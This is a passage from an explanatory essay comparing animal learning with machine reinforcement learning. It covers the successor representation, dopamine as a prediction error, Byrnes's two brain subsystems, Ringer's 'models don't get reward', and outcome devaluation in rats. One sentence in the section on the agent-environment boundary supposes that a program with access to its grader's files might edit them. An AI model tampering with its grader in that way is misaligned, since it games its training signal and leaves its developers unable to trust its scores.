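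MacCorquodale's reply defends the hypothesis against the charge that it is empty, but gives no evidence that it is true. It also leaves open how children learn grammar, because asking ungrammatically, as in "want milk", usually gets a child the milk too. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who had recorded three children, reported that the parents approved or disapproved of what the children said mainly according to whether it was true, not whether it was grammatical. Anyone who thinks reinforcement teaches grammar therefore has to find subtler consequences that favour grammatical sentences.

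### Storing where a path leads

A simple policy-gradient learner would learn nothing from the unrewarded runs in Blodgett's maze, since every return would be zero. A model-based learner could store the layout and plan with it once it had found the food. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced a third method in 1993, the successor representation. A learner that uses it stores how often it expects to visit each place in future, counting later visits for less. In a simplified form of the equations that Menezes and colleagues use,

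M(s, s′) = the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the learner is in s′, if it starts in s

value of s = M(s, s′) × reward in s′, added up over all the places s′

The first line does not mention reward, so the learner can work out M while it explores an empty maze.

Take a corridor of three rooms, A to B to C, with γ at 0.9 and each run ending in C. Starting from A, the learner is in A immediately, in B one step later and in C two steps later. Its stored numbers for A are therefore 1, 0.9 and 0.9², or 0.81. If it then discovers a reward of 1 in C, A is worth

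1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

It can calculate this without running the corridor again. A model-free learner that passes value back one room per run is slower. Suppose this learner starts with no values and, as it leaves each room, replaces that room's value with the reward there plus 0.9 times the value of the next room.

| Run with the reward present | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
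|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In a maze with 14 junctions, this learner would need 15 runs before the first junction gained any value, but Tolman and Honzik's rats improved after one run. Some model-free learners use eligibility traces to pass value back along the whole route in a single run, so fast improvement does not rule out model-free learning. But these learners may also strengthen wrong turns made on the way to the food.

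The successor representation has a weakness that resembles Karn and Munn's finding, because its numbers depend on how the learner behaved while exploring. If the learner went from B to C only half the time and otherwise turned into a dead end, it would store 0.405 for C instead of 0.81, and at first it would value A at half as much. Menezes and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where agents explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. For one group, an exploration trial stopped early if the agent reached the future goal. These agents learned faster afterwards than those whose trials stopped at a wrong place, those that kept exploring for the full time and those that did not explore. The researchers also gave the faster group extra simulated experience of staying at the goal, to imitate the time rats spend in the goal box, and this may have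 contributed to its advantage.

This kind of learner has more trouble with blocked routes. If someone walls off C, the stored 0.81 remains until new experience corrects it, while a model-based learner that knows about the wall can plan a detour immediately. The successor representation can explain Blodgett's results, but a rat that took a truly new shortcut would need something closer to Tolman's map.

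### Learning without reward in neural networks

Modern neural networks do much of their learning without reward. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what would happen next in a car-racing game, using recordings of a car that drove at random and no information about the score. Computer scientists call such a predictor a world model. A much smaller controller then learned to steer for reward, using what the first network had learned. Language models also learn by prediction without reward during pretraining.

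Both networks still learn from the difference between what they predicted and what happened. Rats may also learn layouts this way, so this does not necessarily separate them from machines. A bigger difference may be in what rats and machines can do with the information later.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks often fail to use what they have learned when a new task differs too much from their training. For example, a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may be able to answer whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. The model can easily answer both questions if the original sentence is in its context, which is the text available to it while it answers.

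The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in each model's training data. One test used 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 input symbols with other symbols. For some codes, the training data included the full definition but no encoded messages that used certain symbols. The models could recite these definitions, and they could encode the missing symbols when given the definition. Without it, they got almost none right. Models also scored close to zero on 200 reversed facts left out of the training data, although that data included 19,800 other reversals.

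A third test resembled Tolman's experiments. Agents moved through mazes that each held 20 objects. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training and the other five never did, although the agents passed them many times. The agents later found the five much less reliably than the 15. Training also required the agents to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not simply ignored the five.

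Lampinen and colleagues then placed a relevant past experience in the model's context, usually among some irrelevant ones. This solved the tests with codes and reversed facts. It helped the agents in the mazes, but they still did far worse on the five objects than on the others. The models first had to learn to use the experiences placed in context. When the team removed training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, success on the reversals fell to about 12 per cent, even with the relevant experience in context.

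It isn't clear how far these results apply to large language models, which train on far more varied text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such models sometimes combine facts from separate documents, and their own small models could answer some reversed questions when similar facts revealed the answer. The researchers also chose the relevant memories, whereas an animal or a working system would have to find them.

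They suggest that animals use episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, in a similar way. This would help explain why damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for such memories, stopped latent learning in some experiments with rats. In other experiments, rats with this damage still showed latent learning. Zheng and colleagues also found that mutant mice with no hippocampus or neocortex could learn the labyrinth, though they explored less efficiently and started improving later. Animals therefore probably have more than one way to use what they learned before any reward.

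## Does dopamine carry the error signal of reinforcement learning?

The strongest evidence that animals and machines learn alike comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that learns to predict reward. In the 1990s neuroscientists realised that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys was much like a quantity in this algorithm called the reward prediction error.

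### The reward prediction error

A temporal-difference learner doesn't wait until the end of an attempt to find out whether its prediction was right. After each step, it compares its old prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction:

reward prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

It then adds a fraction of this error to the value of the current state.

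Suppose a light comes on after a long, unpredictable wait, and one step later the learner gets a drop of juice worth 1. The discount γ is 0.9. The value of waiting stays close to 0, because most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting. The light's value also starts at 0. On the first trial, the light causes no error and the juice causes an error of 1. If the learner adds half of this error to the light's value, that value becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0.45 at the light and 0.5 at the juice. After many trials, the light's value approaches 1.

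| Case | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

### Recordings from monkeys

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared these errors with recordings from single dopamine neurons. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light but no longer at the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice would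 have come.

This dip came more than a second after the light, when there was nothing for the neurons to respond to, so the brain must have stored the time at which juice was due. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again responded to it with a burst. A neuron that merely detected juice would fire at every drop, and merely predicting juice would not explain the dip.

The match was not perfect even then. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons gave these responses. They responded the same way to apple and to juice, but hardly at all to a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth. Dips are also smaller than bursts for errors of the same size, possibly because the neurons already fire slowly at rest and cannot slow down much further.

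Later researchers found similar signals in other species and with other methods. *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* (2011) describes a study in which people learned which pictures came before a sweet taste. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose and fell with the errors of a temporal-difference model. Such scans don't measure dopamine itself, so they are weaker evidence than the recordings.

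### Creating an error with a laser

Recordings can't show that an animal learns from the signal. To test that, experimenters needed a situation in which animals normally learn little, such as blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is added to the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and the error is 0.

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used rats genetically modified so that laser light made their dopamine neurons fire. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. Then, for four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. In one group, the laser activated the dopamine neurons whenever the sugar water arrived. A second group got the same stimulation between trials. A third group lacked the modification, so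 the laser did not affect their neurons.

The next day, the researchers presented the flashing light alone, without sugar water. On the first presentation, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time at the port than the other two groups. The difference faded quickly and narrowly missed statistical significance over all three presentations. The artificial burst had apparently taught the rats something they would not otherwise have learned.

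Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser had only made the sugar water more valuable. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, but the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. In another experiment, they replaced the sugar water with plain water or with nothing. Rats normally soon stop visiting the port after such a change. Rats stimulated when the sugar water would have arrived kept visiting, though less than before. Some of this effect lasted into the next day, when the laser was off.

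Other experimenters have suppressed dopamine neurons and produced the effects of a negative error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* also describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one picture before juice and another before juice with stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The monkeys began to prefer the second picture within 20 to 25 repetitions, and their dopamine neurons began to respond to it more strongly. These experiments show that brief changes in dopamine can drive learning, but they are weaker evidence about what the natural signal represents, because a burst could cause learning in more than one way.

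### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard found a second similarity, using an idea from machine learning called distributional reinforcement learning. An ordinary temporal-difference learner predicts only the average reward, while a distributional learner stores many predictions, some higher than others, which together describe how likely each reward is.

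One way to get this range is for predictors to differ in how strongly they adjust to positive and negative errors. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor that adjusts equally to both kinds of error settles at 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to positive errors settles at 7.5, where the upward pull of 3 × (10 − 7.5) balances the downward pull of 1 × 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error of 1.5 for the predictor at 7.5 and a positive error of 3.5 for the one at 2.5.

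If all dopamine neurons signalled the same error, they would all switch from dips to bursts at about the same size of reward. Dabney and colleagues looked at recordings from mice that got one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The neurons switched at different amounts. Those that switched at larger amounts tended to respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory predicts. Random variation between neurons would explain the different switching points, but not this relation.

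### Movement, novelty and threat

Some dopamine neurons respond to events that have little to do with reward. In 2016 Mark Howe and Daniel Dombeck found that many dopamine fibres in the upper part of the striatum became active when mice on a treadmill sped up. In 2022 Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues found that new cues triggered dopamine release in mice even when nothing followed them, and that this response faded with repetition (*Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*). William Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that dopamine neurons connecting to the rear of the striatum respond to threats and help mice learn to avoid them.

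One reply is that different dopamine neurons do different jobs. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) concludes that reward prediction errors are clearest in the neurons that connect the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This reply accounts for much of the evidence on movement and threat, but not for Kutlu's result, which comes from the nucleus accumbens itself. To explain that result, defenders of the theory can treat novelty as a small reward, as programmers do when they add a bonus to make an agent explore. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) instead separates the attention that a new or intense stimulus attracts from its value as a reward.

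*Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) links dopamine neurons in crickets to errors in predicting punishment. Terao and Mizunami's earlier work linked errors in predicting reward to neurons that use another chemical, octopamine. If they are right, insects and mammals may use different chemicals to run a similar algorithm.

### Errors that don't involve value

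A reward prediction error is a single number, so it should be zero when an animal gets a different reward of equal value. In 2017 Chang, Gardner and colleagues tested this with rats in a blocking experiment. Normally, rats learn about an added cue if the expected reward changes flavour, even if they like both flavours equally. When the researchers briefly suppressed dopamine neurons at the time of the reward, the rats did not learn about the cue. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for learning which reward is coming, as well as how good it is.

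Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another, with and without reward. In all three experiments, the rats learned which event followed each cue, but the cues before the stimulation did not become valuable in themselves. This suggests another reading of Steinberg's result, in which the laser led the rats to learn that the light went with sugar water, rather than only making the light valuable.

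Schultz and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 1997. They pointed out that an animal that learned from a single number might approach food when it was thirsty, because the number doesn't identify the reward. They suggested that other brain regions supply the details. In newer versions of the theory, different dopamine neurons signal different errors, for example about flavour or place. Some researchers now propose that dopamine signals errors in a model of what leads to what. If so, it serves model-based learning too, and the original comparison with a simple model-free algorithm described only part of its role.

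### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more radical alternative that drops the reward prediction error. After receiving a reward, an animal looks back in memory for its cause. If a cue came before rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats it as a cause. On this account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning, which include rewards and, later, the cues that lead to them.

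The animal can turn this backward knowledge into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

proportion of cues that reward follows = proportion of rewards that the cue precedes × number of rewards ÷ number of cues

If there are 10 rewards and 20 cues in an hour, and the cue comes before 80 per cent of the rewards, then reward follows 8 of the 20 cues, or 40 per cent. Rewards are usually rarer than sights and sounds, so looking back from each reward may take less work than predicting what will follow every stimulus.

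In most experiments, the two theories predict similar dopamine signals. Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table shows five of these tests.

| What happened to the mice | Prediction of the error theory | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar water got drops at random, every 12 seconds on average | The response to sugar shrinks slightly | It grew, then levelled off |
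| The gap between drops varied | The response is larger after short gaps | It was larger after long gaps |
| The delay from cue to sugar rose from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the cue shrinks | It did not change significantly |
| Sugar stopped following the cue | The response to the cue disappears as the mice learn this | It remained after they stopped licking |
| A second cue came before the first cue's sugar had arrived | Dopamine dips, because the reward seems further off | It rose, but less than for the first cue |

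The first result is especially hard for the error theory to explain. A reward should produce the largest error when it is completely unexpected, and the first drops were the least expected. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the dopamine burst moves gradually from the reward to the cue during learning, as it should if it carries the error of a basic temporal-difference learner, which passes value back only one step per trial. They saw the response to the cue grow, but no gradual shift. Another team had reported such a shift in mice earlier the same year, and Jeong and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the disagreement.

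Defenders can answer many of these results by changing the states they assume the animal uses. In the test with a second cue, for instance, the dip appears only if the learner abandons the first cue when the second comes on. Jeong and colleagues admit they can't rule out every such assumption, but object that a theory can't be shown to be wrong if its defenders can choose its states after seeing the results. Critics made a similar charge against the law of effect when psychologists identified reinforcers only by their effects on behavior. To answer the objection, defenders would have to specify an animal's states from other evidence before looking at its dopamine.

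Qian and colleagues also tested the rival theory, that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues before it. They taught mice that a cue led to reward, then added extra rewards, which came unannounced for some mice and after a different cue for others. In both groups, the original cue now came before a smaller share of all rewards, so under a simple backward-looking theory the link between that cue and reward should weaken about equally. Unannounced rewards weakened it more. An error theory can explain this, because unannounced rewards raise the value of the wait before the original cue, so the cue adds less to it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. If so, the announced rewards would still have supported the general association between a cue and reward. That reply adds an assumption after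 the result, so it needs its own test.

### Dopamine as the rate of learning

Luke Coddington and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from an experience, rather than signaling whether the experience was better than expected. They recorded the face and body movements of mice that were learning to collect sweetened water after a tone. Mice whose dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the first rewards later learned better-timed movements, but did not develop stronger signals of the tone's value. Stimulating these neurons at natural strengths had effects that fitted a model that learned a policy directly, with dopamine controlling the size of each update.

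In the policy-gradient formula, dopamine corresponds to the bracketed term (return minus baseline) under the error theory, and to the step size under Coddington's theory. An extra burst of dopamine should therefore make whatever the animal just did more likely if the error theory is right, but if Coddington's is right, it should enlarge the update without changing its direction.

Steinberg's experiment does not necessarily refute this theory. Learning requires a nonzero error, whatever the step size, but the error in Coddington's model concerns how well the mouse's movements prepared it for the water. That error can differ from zero even when the mouse expects the water.

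*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the last one. The same held for punishments. Mice that get a reward every ten minutes should learn ten times as much from each as mice that get one every minute, so both should learn the same amount in an hour. Standard models with a fixed step size wrongly predict that more pairings in the same time produce more learning. A modeller could fit these results with the error theory by making the step size grow with the gap between rewards. However, the error theory gives no obvious reason to do so, whereas the backward-looking theory does.

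This work has not settled the dispute. Dudhabhate and Costa describe the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but note that it mostly holds in tasks that a simple temporal-difference learner could solve. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it. The case that dopamine signals really resemble reward prediction errors is therefore good for simple predictions in one pathway, but much weaker for dopamine in general.

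### How one signal changes many connections

Suppose that dopamine does carry an error. The brain then has to use it to change the right synapses, the connections between neurons. Each dopamine neuron reaches a great many synapses, so its signal is closer to a broadcast than to a set of individual instructions. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, a synapse changes according to a simple rule:

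change in a connection = learning rate × activity of its input × error

The same error signal reaches every connection, but only those with active inputs change. Because reward often comes after the activity has ended, the activity must leave a temporary record, called an eligibility trace. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found such a trace in slices of mouse striatum. Dopamine enlarged the receiving side of a synapse only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapse had been active.

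Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Each weight gets its own derivative, which depends on all the later weights between it and the output, and a broadcast error doesn't contain this information.

A small network shows why this matters. One input, with an activity of 1, feeds two hidden units through weights of 0.5, so each unit has an activity of 0.5. The first unit raises the logit for action A with a weight of 1, and the second lowers it with a weight of −1. The logit is therefore 0, and if the alternative's logit is fixed at 0, A has a probability of 0.5. The network picks A, and the result is 1 better than expected. With a step size of 1 and the later weights left unchanged, backpropagation changes the first unit's incoming weight by +0.5 and the second's by −0.5.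 The logit becomes 1, and the probability of A rises to 0.73. The broadcast rule raises both incoming weights equally, because the input activity and the error are the same for both. The two units' effects still cancel, so the logit stays at 0 and the probability of A stays at 0.5.

A broadcast can still work if the hidden units vary at random. In 1992 the computer scientist Ronald Williams showed that when each unit strengthens whatever random variation came before a better-than-expected result, the network follows the gradient on average. In the example, A does better when the first unit happens to be more active and the second less active, so over many trials the weights would move in the right directions. But each unit's contribution is hard to detect among the variations of all the others, so the method is slow in large networks. The brain may have other ways to send more specific feedback,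 and the variety among dopamine neurons could supply some of it.

Policy-gradient training broadcasts one number, the return minus a baseline, which multiplies the derivative of every weight, much as dopamine acts on every active synapse under the error theory. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives, which have no known counterpart in the dopamine signal. The timing also differs when a language model gets one score for a whole response, because that score applies equally to the tokens before a mistake and to the mistake itself. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded at the moment the animals' prospects of reward changed. A language model gets a similarly timed signal only if its developers also train a critic to estimate the response's likely score at each token.

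## Where is reward computed, and does the learner receive it?

The formulas for dopamine signals and policy gradients both take reward as an input, without specifying how it is computed. Something in a monkey has to treat juice as good before its dopamine neurons can signal that a drop was better than expected. In a program, some code has to compute the reward as a number. Whether the learner receives its reward, as a rat receives a pellet, depends on which parts of the animal or program we count as the learner.

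### The boundary between agent and environment

Computer scientists usually draw reinforcement learning as a loop between two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back a new state and a reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto assign anything the agent can't change at will to the environment, even if it is inside the agent's body. Under this rule, a robot's motors and sensors are part of its environment, and so are an animal's muscles and skeleton.

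Under this rule, the reward calculation is always part of the environment, even when it happens inside an animal's skull. Sutton and Barto place it there because the reward defines the task. If an agent could set its own reward to any number, it would have nothing to learn. An agent may know how its reward is calculated and still find the task hard, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

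In practice, agents have varying degrees of control over their reward. People cannot simply decide to like a taste, but they can take drugs that act on the brain's reward system, and a program with access to its grader's files might be able to edit them. The convention assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its reward in such ways.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual two-box drawing of agent and environment "seriously misleading" when compared with an animal's reward system, because it shows reward arriving from the outside world. They divide the environment into external and internal parts. For a rat in a Skinner-style experiment, the external environment contains the lever and the food, while the internal environment contains the rat's senses, its muscles and a "critic" that calculates reward. This critic is innate, unlike the one in actor/critic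 methods, which learns to predict returns. The agent exchanges signals only with the internal environment, which supplies states and rewards and turns the agent's decisions into movements.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the agent as only the part of the rat that handles reward-based learning. The agent's "actions" can include releasing a hormone. He also distinguishes a reward, which is an object or event such as a pellet, from the reward signal that the brain produces in response. The agent receives only the signal, which corresponds to the number that computer scientists call a reward.

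The new drawing also affects the distinction psychologists often make between working for food and doing something for its own sake, as when monkeys spend hours on mechanical puzzles. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the reward signals for both come from inside the animal. Both also depend on the outside world and on the animal's internal state, so the source of the signal can't distinguish the two motives.

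### An inherited critic

In machine learning, the reward signal usually comes from a function that a person has programmed, as Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem*. An animal instead inherits its critic, the part of it that computes reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto used a simulation to investigate what kind of critic evolution might favour.

Their simulated animals lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An animal's fitness, which stood for reproductive success, rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning fixed rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The animals learned from these rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

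| Animal's condition | Reward in the most successful function |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

This function makes thirst unpleasant for a hungry animal, although thirst does not directly reduce fitness. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some functions kept the animals less thirsty but left them with lower fitness. An inherited reward can therefore serve reproduction better if it also covers things that only indirectly affect reproduction.

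### How food becomes a reward signal

When sugar touches a rat's tongue, nerves carry signals from its taste cells to the brainstem, the part of the brain that connects to the spinal cord. The brainstem alone can partly evaluate the taste. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats after cutting the connections between the brainstem and the rest of the brain. The rats no longer fed themselves, but when the researchers put liquids in their mouths, they still swallowed sugar water and rejected bitter quinine.

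Signals from the gut arrive later, many through the vagus nerve, which also leads to the brainstem. In 2018 Wenfei Han and colleagues found that mice would work to have a laser activate vagus neurons from the gut, and that this activation released dopamine in the striatum. This helps explain how Sclafani's animals came to prefer a flavour because of sugar that bypassed their mouths.

The hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem, adds information about the body's needs. Some of its neurons respond to the hormones ghrelin, which an empty stomach releases, and leptin, which body fat releases. The hypothalamus also connects to dopamine neurons, so hunger can change how strongly they respond to the same food.

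The critic in the diagram therefore stands for several circuits that work at different speeds. Taste signals reach the brain in a fraction of a second, while many gut signals take minutes.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the whole brain along similar lines. His "learning subsystem" makes up over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his account, its output is useless at the start of life and improves only through learning. His "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It triggers inherited reactions and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests that the cortex may learn in similar ways in squirrels and people, but that a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts while a person's rewards high social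 status.

Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it might be a diving bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will do so, so it can't connect them to running. The brainstem has a separate visual area that can trigger the reaction from birth. For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as money or popularity, so anyone who thinks it rewards popularity has to explain how it detects popularity.

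Some neuroscientists find this division useful. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses it, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers anatomical evidence. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but recent atlases of brain cells show that deeper structures, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, have the greatest variety of neuron types. To explain this, the preprint proposes that the learning subsystem grows by repeating the same modules, while the steering subsystem grows by adding specialised cells.

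This pattern fits Byrnes's account but doesn't establish it. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently.

Curiosity also blurs the division. Whether a view is new to a monkey depends on what it has already seen, and the learning subsystem stores that information. Byrnes accepts that signals from the learning subsystem can feed into the reward calculation, and that saying which subsystem computes reward is then a little arbitrary.

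### How a score changes a language model

Suppose a developer is training a language model to write programs, and the prompt asks for one that sorts a list of names. A typical training step has four parts.

1. The network takes in the prompt and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the response is complete.
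2. A separate program runs the response on some test lists. It returns 1 if every list comes out sorted and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software subtracts the baseline. With three passes in eight attempts, as in the earlier example, a pass counts as 0.625.
4. Backpropagation supplies each weight's derivative for the log-probability of the response. The training software multiplies it by 0.625 and by the step size, then adds the result to the weight. With a derivative of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight rises by 0.00125.

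The score is never an input to the network. Suppose two identical copies of the model write the same response, but a bug makes one copy's checker return 0 instead of 1. Both networks perform the same computation while writing, and the different scores affect only how their weights are updated afterward.

The new weights need not record that the response earned a reward either. When the bracketed term in the policy-gradient formula is positive, the update from one response is the same as training the model to imitate that response, as in pretraining, with a step 0.625 times as large.

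Whether the learner receives the reward therefore depends on what "learner" means. The agent in Barto's diagram includes the learning procedure, which receives the reward, but the network that generates the responses does not receive it.

### Ringer's argument

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, uses this point to criticise a common explanation of reinforcement learning, in which a dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits and a model learns because it wants reward. If the model were conscious, he suggests, it would wake up with no memories, take some actions, lose consciousness and wake up slightly altered, without ever seeing a score. He compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. Ringer concludes that reward selects models rather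 than giving them an incentive.

His argument shows that basic reinforcement learning can work on a model that has no desires. Training might produce a model that pursues a goal, but the method doesn't require this.

The comparison with breeding is less convincing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, one reader replied that a biscuit goes into a dog's stomach, not its brain. Signals from the tongue and nose cause the brain to release chemicals, which change its connections. This process is more like a weight update than breeding, and training usually adjusts one network rather than choosing among a hundred. Another reader warned that talk of selection can also mislead, because a policy that would score highly may never emerge if no series of small improvements leads to it from the current policy. Ringer agreed that these are separate questions.

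The dog and the network still differ because the dog also tastes the biscuit. It can remember the taste, learn what comes before it and notice when it is missing. A network's weights also store information from training, so a network, like a person, can name the capital of France after earlier text has changed its connections. But the basic update gives the network no experience of the score that it could store in this way.

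### Learners that do take in reward

Ringer's description fits basic policy-gradient methods, but some other systems take reward as an input. A Decision Transformer learns from recordings that pair each action with the return that followed. Its user then specifies a high return, and the network produces actions that usually preceded such returns. Ringer accepts that these networks "get" reward, though he doesn't think they want it.

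In 2016 two teams, one led by Jane Wang and the other by Yan Duan, trained networks that took in their previous action and its reward at every step. After training, such a network could try two slot machines, find which paid more and keep choosing it, with its weights fixed. During training, reward both changed the weights and gave the network information about the result of its last action.

Other systems predict reward. DeepMind's MuZero learns to predict the rewards in video games and uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In actor/critic methods, the critic learns from the rewards and often shares layers with the actor. The shared layers learn to predict reward as well as to choose actions, but they still don't take the actual reward as an input.

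A developer can also put scores in a language model's prompt. In 2023 Chengrun Yang and colleagues gave models lists of earlier solutions with their scores and asked for better ones. The models could use the scores like any other text, without a change in their weights. A model that writes programs may also run tests before it finishes its answer. If the grader will use the same tests, the results give the model information about its likely score.

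### Learning for life

Without such additions, a language model can only infer facts about its reward, for example from a prompt that looks like a test or from pretraining text that describes how developers grade responses.

Animals also keep learning after an experimenter finishes training them. If a lever stops delivering food, a rat gradually presses it less. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model keeps writing the way training favoured, even though no one is scoring its responses any more. A user's praise or complaint can affect later replies in the same conversation, because it is part of the text the model takes in, but it doesn't change the weights. The developer may use such feedback to train a later version.

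Reinforcement learning doesn't require any of this. Developers could show a model its score after each response, as Wang's and Duan's teams did with simpler networks. They could also save past attempts and results in a file for the model to read before a new task. Or they could update the weights during use, but new training can damage old skills, and they would have to keep testing the model as it changes.

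Grill and Norgren's rats swallowed sugar water guided only by an innate circuit in the brainstem. Even if a language model were shown its score, it would have no such built-in response to the text "score: 1", so any effect of that text on its behaviour would have to come from training.

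## What does a rewarded animal come to want?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food could be pressing for any of three reasons. It may press out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the press regardless of what follows. Thorndike thought his cats acquired only habits of this kind. The rat may instead want the food and know that pressing produces it. Or it may want the reward signal, the activity that food causes in its brain, and care about food only as a way to get that signal. During training, the rat would behave much the same in all three cases, because the press, the food and the signal always occur together.

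### Making the food worthless

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at the University of Cambridge, published a test of whether an animal acts out of habit or out of a desire for food. The test, called outcome devaluation, has three steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several rounds of this it eats far fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group get the same pellets and injections, but far enough apart that they go on liking the pellets.
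3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

If the rat presses out of habit, it should press as often as the comparison rats, because its illness had nothing to do with the lever. If it presses to get pellets, it can press less by combining two things it learned separately: pressing brings pellets, and pellets are now disgusting.

The last step has to take place without food, because a disgusting pellet after each press could weaken even a pure habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that had earlier been exposed to amphetamine and kept pressing after the experimenters devalued their food. When pressing produced the food again, a group that had received no further drug soon pressed less.

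Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less than the comparison group did, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). So the rats must have learned what the lever produced, which Thorndike's account does not allow. But they did not stop altogether, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habitual.

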